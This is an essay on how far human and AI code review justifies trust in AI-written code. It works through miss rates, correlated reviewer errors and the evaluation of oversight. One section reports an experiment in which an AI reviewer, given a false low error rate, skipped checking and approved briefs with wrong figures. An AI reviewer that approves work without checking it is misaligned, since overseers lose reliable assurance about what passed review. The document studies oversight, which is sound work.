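# How much confidence human review of AI output justifies, compared with code review between engineers

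## What review is and how its failures are measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a finished change to a program before the team accepts it. The formal version goes back to Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which described a procedure that IBM teams had been following for about three years. Most software organisations now use a much lighter process.

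Companies also cite human review as a reason to trust work that no person wrote. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that 75% of the company's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers." How much assurance that approval provides depends on how many faults engineers let through when they review.

### One change from start to finish

Suppose an engineer has to stop a billing program from charging late fees on bills that customers pay on the due date. She edits about twenty lines, runs the program's automated tests and opens a pull request, which submits her proposed change for review before she merges it into the code base. A colleague opens the request in a web tool and sees the "diff", which shows the old lines against the new ones. He doesn't see the rest of the program unless he looks for it. He comments on particular lines, asking what happens when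 the due date falls on a public holiday and asking for a clearer variable name. She fixes both and uploads a new version. He reads it again, and when he has no more comments, he approves the change and she merges it. If he had thought the whole approach was wrong, he would not have approved it, and she would have reworked the change or dropped it.

The holiday comment concerns a defect, which is a fault that makes work fail its requirement. The variable name is a matter of style, not a defect. If the colleague had never thought about holidays, he would still have approved the change, and the fault would have become an escaped defect, one that passes review and reaches the accepted work.

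*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) documented this process at Google using logs of about 9 million reviewed changes, 12 interviews and a survey with 44 responses. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours, including waiting time. More than 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments and fixes. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, and the median developer reviewed four changes a week. Automated tests and style checks ran alongside human review, so the reviewer was never the only safeguard.

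According to the code review chapter of Google's book on engineering practice, an engineer who marks a change "looks good to me" vouches that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the code base must also agree that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language must agree that it follows the accepted style, though one person often does all three. The chapter encourages engineers to approve a change that improves the code base instead of holding out for a perfect one. It treats review as one of several layers of defence, so an engineer who approves a change is not certifying that it has no defects.

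Reviewers do more than look for defects. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied teams at Microsoft and found that catching defects was the main motive for review, but that reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. The early Google employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was code other developers could understand, and that another was for more than one person to know each piece of it. When the researchers asked engineers about a change that had just been reviewed, only 2 of the 44 respondents said that the comments had found a bug. This doesn't measure the reviewers' skill, because nobody knew how many of those changes contained a bug.

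Review also assigns responsibility. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contributor's legal right to submit code. A human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, add the line, and take full responsibility for the contribution. A team can get all of these benefits from a review that misses a serious defect. Defects are the main concern from here on, because customers will mostly care about them when a company offers engineers' approval as a reason to trust AI-written code.

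### The older, heavier procedure

A Fagan inspection was a meeting with assigned roles, usually filled by four people: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably came from an unrelated project. After an overview, the participants studied the material alone, using checklists and a ranking of error types found in recent inspections. Then they met, and one of them, usually the coder, explained the logic piece by piece while the others looked for errors. The moderator recorded each error with its type and severity. Nobody was supposed to discuss solutions, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. Sessions stopped at two hours because teams tended to find fewer errors after that. The author then reworked the code, and the moderator checked that every problem was fixed. If the rework changed more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspected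 everything again.

For systems programming, Fagan gave a pace of 150 lines of code an hour in the meeting and a total of 90 to 100 person-hours for one complete inspection. A Google engineer reviewing a 24-line diff, with an afternoon of other work to do, is following a different practice, so a success rate measured for one does not apply to the other. The idea of a defect does apply to both. Fagan's definition of an error covered any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from achieving its specified results.

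### When an AI system writes the change

The review steps on the screen stay the same when the author is an AI coding agent, a program that takes a task in plain language, edits the files, runs the tests and opens the pull request. With a human author, two people have usually worked through a change by the time it merges, and one of them knows why each line is there. With an agent, the engineer who asked for the change may be the first person to read it. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, does not let the person who asked its Copilot agent for a change supply any of the approvals a project requires, so another reviewer has to (*Review output from Copilot*).

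Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that such rules preserve a formality. He starts from the assumption behind traditional review, that one person independently checks another's work. An AI system can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code with subtle errors that do not show in a diff. It also produces more changes than before, while reviewers' hours stay fixed. He concludes that reviewers approve what looks right and passes the tests, and that their approval provides no genuine assurance. He proposes that independent agents review most changes and people review the risky ones. This is a position paper without new data, and its premises do not support so strong a conclusion. Reviewers who miss most of the subtle errors still remove some faults. Their approval would carry no information only if they rejected faulty changes no more often than sound ones, and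 only measurement can show whether that is the case.

AI systems also review code. Copilot's reviews have normally been comments, which GitHub does not count toward the approvals a project requires. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give approvals that do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. When it is on, a recorded approval no longer shows that a second person read the change.

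An AI reviewer may also share the author's weaknesses. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer at OpenAI that is the same underlying model as the system whose code it checks. This risks correlated errors, where the author and reviewer tend to fail on the same cases. The OpenAI team looks for indirect signs of this and concedes that no clean direct measurement exists.

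People who write about human oversight of AI mostly judge it by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, require that it reliably reduce the risks of using the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that this is awkward, because developers build many AI systems to do better than human experts, and then the same imperfect experts end up overseeing them.

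A second question is what standard AI-assisted oversight should meet. The term covers review in which an AI system finds or ranks problems for a person to decide on, and review in which the AI system decides alone. One could demand that it catch everything, or only that it beat the human baseline, which is the measured error rate of ordinary human reviewers on the same task. The lower standard is fair, since nobody expected engineers to be perfect, but meeting it might not be worth much because experiments suggest that engineers miss a large share of defects. Arguing for either standard requires data.

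### Counting what a reviewer gets wrong

Take 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and a reviewer who approves or rejects each one. The figures are invented.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of submitted changes that are faulty before review, here 20%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer catches, 12 of 20 or 60%. The miss rate is the remainder, 8 of 20 or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer rejects, 4 of 80 or 5%. Precision is the share of rejections that were correct, 12 of 16 or 75%.

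A detection rate means little without one of the other figures beside it, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every fault. Langer and colleagues treat the oversight of AI outputs as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell faulty output from sound output and how readily they object. Detection also depends on working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poor interfaces, too little time, and shortfalls in attention, motivation and training among the things that impair it. A miss rate therefore describes a reviewer in a particular setting, and the same engineer may do much worse on a busier day.

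How ready a reviewer should be to object depends on costs. Trębacz and colleagues wanted their AI reviewer to raise the findings that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P stands for a probability and C for a cost. Say a real defect would cost an hour to repair later, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false one wastes five minutes more. A finding with a 75% chance of being right is then worth about 34 minutes (45 − 10 − 1.25). At a 10% chance it loses 8.5 minutes (6 − 10 − 4.5), and the reviewer would do better to keep quiet. The OpenAI team accepted a somewhat lower detection rate on these grounds, reasoning that engineers will bypass a noisy tool. The balance would shift if an escaped defect could cost a week.

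Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of changes that are faulty. If only 5 of 100 changes are faulty, the same reviewer, working at the same rates, catches 3 of them and rejects nearly 5 sound ones, so precision falls from 75% to about 39%. A precision figure from a code base with many faults will therefore overstate the same reviewer's precision on one with few.

Studies also differ in what they count. The table counts whole changes, while many experiments count single defects. If a reviewer rejects a change over one of its three defects, the reviewer has caught the faulty change but found only a third of its defects. When the author fixes that defect and resubmits, the other two may well pass review.

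### Deciding what was there to find

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which changes were faulty. For real changes, nobody knows this for certain, so each study uses a reference standard, which is whatever it treats as the truth about the defects present. Three reference standards are common.

In **seeded-defect studies**, researchers put faults into the code on purpose and count how many the reviewers find. The researchers know exactly what they planted, but planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the ones engineers and AI systems produce themselves.

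**Defects found later.** One way to measure how much a review missed is to count the defects that testing and use reveal afterward. Fagan defined "error detection efficiency" as the percentage of the errors present before an inspection that the inspection finds. His best-known example is a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found 8 more. Acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so the efficiency was 38 out of 46, or 82%. Any defect that nobody has run into yet is missing from the total, which makes the calculated efficiency higher than the true one.

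**Defects that human reviewers reported.** This standard takes little work to set up because old review comments supply the answers, and studies of AI reviewers can use it to measure how many known problems a model finds. Its main fault is that any defect the people missed counts as absent. Trębacz and colleagues ran a related test, using problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. They acknowledge that if their reviewer proposes something new, people must check whether it is right. A study that skips that checking will count a real defect as a false alarm if no person had noticed it before.

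## What a passed review justifies: the probability argument

A reviewer approves two kinds of change: sound ones, and faulty ones whose faults the reviewer missed. How far anyone should trust an approval depends on the mix. Write p for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. Faulty changes that pass make up p·m of all submissions, and sound changes that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that an approved change is faulty is therefore

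P(faulty | passed) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The evidence here is the approval.

### One approval

With illustrative values of p = 0.20, m = 0.40 and f = 0.10, 20 of every 100 changes are faulty, and the reviewer approves 8 of them. The reviewer also approves 72 of the 80 sound changes. Of the 80 approved changes, 8 are faulty, so review has cut the risk from 20% to 10%.

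Halving the risk is useful, but a customer who hears that an engineer approved the code probably assumes the chance of a fault is below one in ten. A release that bundles 20 such changes has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of containing at least one faulty change, if faults in different changes are independent.

The 10% applies only to changes that pass on the first reading. Authors usually fix a rejected change and submit it again. If every fix worked, all 100 changes would eventually merge and 8 of them would be faulty, a rate of 8%. The rate would be higher if some fixes failed.

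The miss rate matters much more than the false alarm rate. A reviewer who never rejected a sound change but missed 40% of the faulty ones would leave a 9.1% risk that an approved change is faulty. A reviewer who kept the 10% false alarm rate but missed only 20% of the faulty changes would leave a 5.3% risk. The reason is easier to see in odds. Before review, the odds that a change is faulty are 1 to 4. An approval multiplies them by m/(1 − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. With the original rates, this is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, which brings the odds to 1 to 9.

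The remaining risk depends just as much on the base rate, which is the share of the author's submissions that are faulty. The same reviewer's approval leaves a 2.3% risk if 5% of submissions are faulty and a 31% risk if half are. So approval of an experienced colleague's routine fix can justify a very different level of trust from approval of an AI agent's attempt at something it does badly, even when the same engineer reviews both with the same care. If a company reports only the share of its code that engineers approved, outsiders can't work out the remaining risk, because they also need to know how often reviewers miss faults and how often submissions are faulty.

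### A second reviewer

The team could also require a second approval from someone with the same error rates. If the two reviewers err independently, the second approves 40% of the 8 faulty changes that the first approved, or 3.2, and 90% of the 72 sound ones, or 64.8. The risk that a change approved by both is faulty falls to 3.2 out of 68, or about 4.7%.

That result assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent. If the second reviewer instead misses 70% of the faulty changes that the first missed, while their false alarms remain independent, then 5.6 faulty changes get through alongside the same 64.8 sound ones. The risk is then about 8%. If the two always reach the same verdict, the risk stays at 10%, and the team spends twice the hours without learning anything more.

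The table shows how these cases depend on the base rate, assuming m = 0.40 and f = 0.10 for each reviewer.

| Faulty before review | After one approval | After two, errors independent | After two, second misses 70% of what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 31% | 16% | 26% |

Requiring a second approval also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes, independently of the other, at least one of them will object to 19%. In the 70% case, the team accepts mistaken objections to nearly twice as many sound changes to reduce the risk by two percentage points. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how correlated the reviewers' misses are.

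### Why two reviewers miss the same faults

Two people who work separately do not necessarily err independently. The clearest argument for this comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently. In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others.

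Their model starts from a large population of programmers who could have taken the job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on x. Pick two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On input x both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails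 with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25, even though neither coin influences the other.

The algebra carries over to reviewers if θ is the share of reviewers who would miss a particular fault. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each is missed by 5% of reviewers, while the other half are hard and each is missed by 75%. The average miss rate is 40%, as before. But 94% of the faults the first reviewer misses are hard, so a second reviewer misses about 71% of the faults the first one missed. An ordinary spread between easy and hard faults is therefore enough to produce the pessimistic case in the table, even if the reviewers have no shared training, are not friends and are not lazy.

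A third reviewer helps even less than it would if reviewers missed faults independently. With this mix of faults, one reviewer misses 40%, two together miss 28% and three together miss 21%. Two independent reviewers would miss 16%, and three would miss 6.4%. Eckhardt and Lee also describe cases in which adding versions makes a voting system worse, because most versions get certain inputs wrong and outvote the few that get them right. This can't happen in code review if each reviewer can block a change, because requiring another approval can't let an extra fault through. But more approvals don't help catch a fault that nobody could notice from the diff.

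This effect is large for very reliable systems. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. They assumed that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and that no input defeats more than a tenth of the programs, which is fairly mild variation. If the programs failed independently, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but under these assumptions it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee chose these distributions themselves because nobody had measured any, and they called for data.

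*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the specification for a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

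Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies an expected number of about 126 if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures.

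Some of the shared faults were misconceptions that a reviewer could easily hold too. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not in borderline cases when a computer's precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble. That fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

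Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the one-off slips and leave the common misconceptions behind. Reviewers normally see a change after the automated tests have run, so if this is right, the remaining faults would be disproportionately the kind that people share. A miss rate measured on a random sample of faults would then understate how often reviewers miss the faults that reach them.

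The experiment has limits. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and everyone worked on the same problem. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. They also studied writing, not reviewing, and spotting someone else's wrong assumption may be easier than avoiding it oneself. Still, the experiment shows that separate work does not guarantee independent errors, and the 4.7% figure depends on assuming that it does.

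AI systems have the same problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the same specification, five agent products, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. On the million inputs, two or more of those programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions, where many agents computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference to which inputs failed. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

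Combining programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Voting removed failures that only one program had, including those of an outlier that failed over 10,000 times. It could not remove shared failures, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. Monperrus has proposed that independent agents review most code changes, but his experiment suggests that switching products is unlikely to make them independent.

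Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit remains in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest-style problems and simulated majority votes. Five-version votes raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, votes achieved less than 30% of that gain. If failures are correlated in reviewing as they are in writing, an AI reviewer built on a different model from the one that wrote the code should catch more mistakes than the same model would, but considerably fewer than a reviewer whose failures were independent. That is an inference, since neither experiment had models review each other's code.

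### More changes, same reviewers

The arithmetic so far gives the risk in one approved change, but users are affected by the total number of faults, which is the number of changes submitted multiplied by p·m. A team that submits 1,000 changes a month at the illustrative rates lets 80 faulty ones through. If it starts using AI agents and submits 3,000, with the same base rate and equally careful reviewers, it lets 240 through, even though each approval justifies as much confidence as before.

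Reviewers will probably not stay equally careful, since their hours don't triple. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a simple law from search theory to people who check AI output, and the law gives a rough idea of how much more they will miss. If someone looks steadily for a fault that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. The miss rate is therefore e^(−V/κ).

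Suppose a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on a change misses 40% of faulty changes. The table shows what happens as the number of changes grows and the team splits 500 reviewing hours a month equally among them. The base rate is still 20%, and the false alarm rate is 10%.

| Changes a month | Minutes for each | Miss rate | Faulty changes let through | Risk in an approved change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
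| 1,000 | 30 | 40% | 80 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 63% | about 250 | 15% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 74% | about 440 | 17% |

Tripling the volume multiplies the faults that escape review by about five and a half. To get back to 80 a month, the share of faulty submissions would have to fall from 20% to under 4%. An AI agent that good would be worth using, but the team would have to know that its fault rate was that low.

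The law assumes that all faults are equally hard to find, which the previous argument gives reason to doubt. With the mix of easy and hard faults described earlier, cutting a review from 30 minutes to 10 raises the miss rate to about 64% instead of 74%, because reviewers still catch many of the easy faults quickly. The number of escaped faults would still grow nearly fivefold.

### Estimating what got through

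All of this assumes that the miss rate is known. A team can estimate its own miss rate with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was presumably about half of the population.

In review, two people read the same work separately and compare lists. Suppose one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%, so the 10 defects on the second list should be about half of the total. The general formula is

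estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / (number on both lists),

which here gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain. The appeal of the method is that it needs neither seeded defects nor months of waiting for users to complain.

Unfortunately it also needs every defect to be equally easy to find. When some are easy, both reviewers find those, the overlap grows, and the formula mistakes agreement about the easy defects for thoroughness. The error can be large. Take a document with 40 defects, of which 20 are easy and each reviewer finds 95% of them, while 20 are hard and each finds 25%. On average each reviewer reports 24 defects, with about 19 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 30. Since the two lists hold nearly 29 different defects, the team concludes that one remains, when the true number is about 11. (Reviewers who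 look for different things, say one for security holes and one for slow code, produce the opposite error, because their lists overlap too little.)

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) checked such estimates against real inspections of requirements documents. They compared several versions of the method, including some that allow for differences in reviewers' skill and in how hard defects are to find. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. This is useful for a formal inspection with four or more reviewers, but everyday code review usually has only one, and the method relies on the overlap between different reviewers' lists of defects.

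A team can also thoroughly audit a random sample of work that has already passed review. If the auditors find nothing wrong in n cases, then by the rule of three the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of faulty work is no higher than about 3/n. If the true rate is q, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − q)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean audits therefore support a claim that fewer than 10% of approved changes are faulty, and 300 support a claim of fewer than 1%.

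The rule assumes a random sample and an audit that catches every fault. A second reading by an ordinary colleague will not catch every fault. If the colleague would catch only 30% of the faults the first reviewer missed, as in the correlated case above, 300 clean readings support a limit of 3.3%, not 1%. The sample must also come from the same kind of work as the changes the team wants to vouch for, so the count must restart when the model or the type of task changes.

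For the most demanding uses, no realistic number of clean cases is enough. Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion cases would take three billion clean ones. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They add that using separately written versions does not solve the problem, because no experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

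### When checking pays

Review never removes all the risk, but it can remove enough to justify the time it takes. To judge when it does, Lijo, an independent researcher, weighs the minutes a reviewer spends against the minutes someone else later loses to an escaped error. Suppose that checking a draft takes 27 minutes and an escaped error wastes 600. If the check catches every error, it saves an average of 600q minutes per draft, where q is the share of drafts that contain an error. Checking every draft is then better than checking none when 600q is greater than 27, which means q must be above 27/600, or 4.5%.

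When the check catches only a share d of the errors, the threshold rises to 27/(600 × d). In the running example, 20% of changes are faulty and the first reviewer catches 60% of them, so the threshold is 7.5% and the first review is clearly worth its cost. It leaves a risk of 10%. For a second, independent reviewer the threshold would again be 7.5%, so that review would also be worth its cost. But if the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first, they may catch only 30% of what is left. The threshold is then 15%, and with a remaining risk of 10% the team would do better to release the change and pay for the occasional error.

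A reviewer can also check for a while and stop. Lijo works out how long a sensible person would look under the search law described earlier, if finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and letting it escape loses 600 minutes. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, the person should not check at all. Above that, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and 0.85% of drafts still contain an escaped error whether the drafter errs 5% of the time or 50%. Better AI drafts therefore make the work faster but not more reliable until their error rate falls below 0.85%. This result assumes an idealised checker and depends on the search law. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the escape rate did not stay constant.

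For every detection curve, people who overestimate a drafter's reliability check less than people who judge it correctly, or at least no more, and let through at least as many errors. In Lijo's example, overestimating reliability tenfold saves the reviewer about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Underestimating it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. So the miss rate in Bayes' formula depends partly on the reviewer's beliefs, and an author's good reputation can raise that rate.

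Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, using a one-page brief with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. The reports were all filed after the models' training data was collected, so the models could not have memorised the figures. In the main tests, each draft had either one deliberately wrong figure or none. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each error that got past review, the same values as above.

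When Lijo gave the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer generally switched from making no lookups to checking every line close to the 4.5% threshold. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of the reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half checked every line, and at 10% and above, all of them did. Almost no reviews checked only some of the figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

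Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were faulty, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and made none in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Using the times the experiment assigned to checks and errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors. The reviewer missed errors because it didn't look for them. In all 20 reviews where it opened a line exposing the wrong figure, it made the correction. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

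This small experiment tested one model that had explicit prices in its instructions, and it is not direct evidence about people, whose reasons for skipping a check include boredom and deadlines. It does show that a reviewer can be able to find an error and still approve the work, which a test of ability alone would not reveal.

Lijo's data also include a case where the rule of three supports skipping review. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. That puts an upper bound of about 2.1% on its error rate for such briefs, below the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. About 67 briefs without a mistake would have been enough to bring the bound down to 4.5%. Lijo compared drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet against having Sonnet write the brief alone. In the 20 briefs compared, the review found no mistakes because there were none, and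 the two-model arrangement cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long.

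## Experiments on how many defects human code reviewers find

The worked examples used an invented miss rate of 40%. Since the 1970s, experiments have measured real miss rates by giving reviewers code with known faults. The results vary with the reviewers, the code and the instructions, but in the experiments that yield an average, reviewers missed between about a quarter and two thirds of the faults.

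### Short programs with known faults

Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, studied 59 experienced programmers attending a course for IBM staff. He gave them a program of 63 statements that formats text line by line and contained 15 known faults. Two groups of 16 tested the program by running it, one with the source code and one without. The other 27 formed nine review teams of three. Each reviewer studied the code alone with no time limit, and the team then met for up to 90 minutes to collect what its members had found.

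Participants in Myers's experiment found only about a third of the faults on average, according to Lott and Rombach's survey of the early experiments. Reviewers and testers did not differ significantly in the number they found. A typical team of three reviewers therefore missed about ten of the fifteen faults in a program that would fit on a page or two, and it spent more time per fault than the testers did. Myers had told the testers to continue until they believed they had found every fault, so on average they stopped with about ten still undetected. Participants concentrated on ordinary inputs, neglected unusual ones, and overlooked many failures that their own tests had revealed.

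Myers did not assign people to methods at random, and most used the one they knew best, so his comparison between methods is weak. This affects the low overall detection rate less. Myers also found that pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings did best on both faults found and cost, as one would expect if each person found some faults the other missed.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) reports a larger comparison in three rounds, the first two with 42 students and the third with 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals wrote ground software for satellites and had ten years' experience on average. Each professional worked on three Fortran programs of 147 to 365 lines, reading the code of one, testing another against its specification, and devising tests for the third that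 would execute every statement. Each program had six to twelve faults. Many were mistakes the original programmers had made, and the researchers added others.

The readers used stepwise abstraction. A reader takes the smallest blocks of the program, writes down what each one does, and combines these notes until they describe the whole program. The reader then compares that description with the official specification. Lott and Rombach think this may be considerably more rigorous than an ordinary inspection. However, the programs had no comments, which Basili and Selby describe as a worst case for code readers.

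The professionals found and recorded about half of the possible failures, averaged over the three techniques. Code reading did best, so the readers presumably found somewhat more than half, and they took about as long as the testers. They had a four-hour tutorial beforehand, but most of their previous experience was in testing programs against a specification. In one group of students, reading was no better than testing against the specification, and in the other no technique stood out.

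Basili and Selby also asked participants to estimate what share of the faults they had found, and the code readers gave the most accurate estimates. Perhaps writing out what every block does helped them recognize which blocks they did not understand.

One of the programs was Myers's text formatter, translated into Fortran. Myers had counted fifteen faults in it. Basili and Selby kept the faults from his article except for some of the more controversial ones, and their version had nine. A reviewer who found five faults included in both counts would have a detection rate of 33% by Myers's count and 56% by theirs. Since researchers disagreed about the faults even in this 63-statement program, differences of a few percentage points between studies of larger programs probably mean little.

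Hetzel's 1976 experiment, which Lott and Rombach also describe, had the opposite result, with participants who read the code finding fewer faults than those who ran tests. The 39 participants were graduate students and professionals with over three years' experience on average. They had up to 3.5 or 4.5 hours for each program, depending on the program, and Hetzel paid them between $75 and $200 depending on their performance. Results varied more with the program than with the technique, and the best participants did two to three times as well as the worst. Even the testers noticed only about half of the failures their tests revealed.

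These experiments suggest that experienced people given hours to check a short program, and a reason to try, will commonly miss half of its faults. The experiments do not settle whether people should read code or run it.

### Where "50 to 90%" comes from

Advocates of review often quote a much higher rate. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading of Code*, report others' claim that inspections can detect and correct between 50% and 90% of the defects in a software artefact. They cite two works for this claim, including Gilb and Graham's book on software inspection.

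The 50 to 90% range describes formal inspections of the kind Fagan introduced at IBM, not everyday review. The word "artefact" covers requirements and design documents as well as code. Fagan's own example from Aetna, at 82%, is near the top of the range, but it excludes defects that nobody had found yet. The range therefore doesn't support the claim that an engineer who approves a pull request between other tasks will catch that share of its defects.

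Laitenberger and colleagues measured how well a careful form of code inspection can work. Sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom took part during a training course, 20 in each of three rounds. They reviewed modules of 375 to 915 lines of C code from the company's running systems. For each round, either the developer who wrote the code or a very experienced developer planted defects of the kind that testing usually finds and that automatic tools could not detect. If a participant reported a real defect that nobody had planted, the researchers added it to the module's defect list and rechecked everyone's reports. The final lists had between 8 and 16 defects per module.

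Participants worked alone, with no time limit, using a specification that the researchers treated as free of defects. The researchers then combined the results of two people into a team score. On average, these pairs found 58% to 78% of the defects, depending on the round and the reading method.

Everyday review usually has one reviewer, who would find a smaller share of the defects than a pair. If two partners are equally good and miss defects independently, a team rate of 58% corresponds to about 35% for each person, and a team rate of 78% to about 53%. If the partners tend to miss the same defects, each person's rate must be higher to produce the same team result. These individual rates are calculated from the team averages rather than measured, but they are roughly similar to the results of Myers and of Basili and Selby.

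The experiment's main purpose was to compare two ways of reading code. In one, both partners used a one-page checklist of 27 questions, such as whether every variable has a value before the program uses it. In the other, called perspective-based reading, the partners took different roles. One acted as a code analyst and wrote a description of what each function did. The other acted as a tester, wrote test cases and worked out by hand what the code would do with them. Each developer used both methods, on different modules.

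Teams that read from different perspectives found more defects. The difference was clear in two of the three rounds and uncertain in the third. The average effect across all three was about one standard deviation, which is conventionally considered large. Reviewers evidently miss defects partly because of how they read, and a method that makes them reconstruct the code's behaviour can help. The study didn't compare either method with the developers' usual practice, an informal check at their own desks, so it can't show how much either one improved on that.

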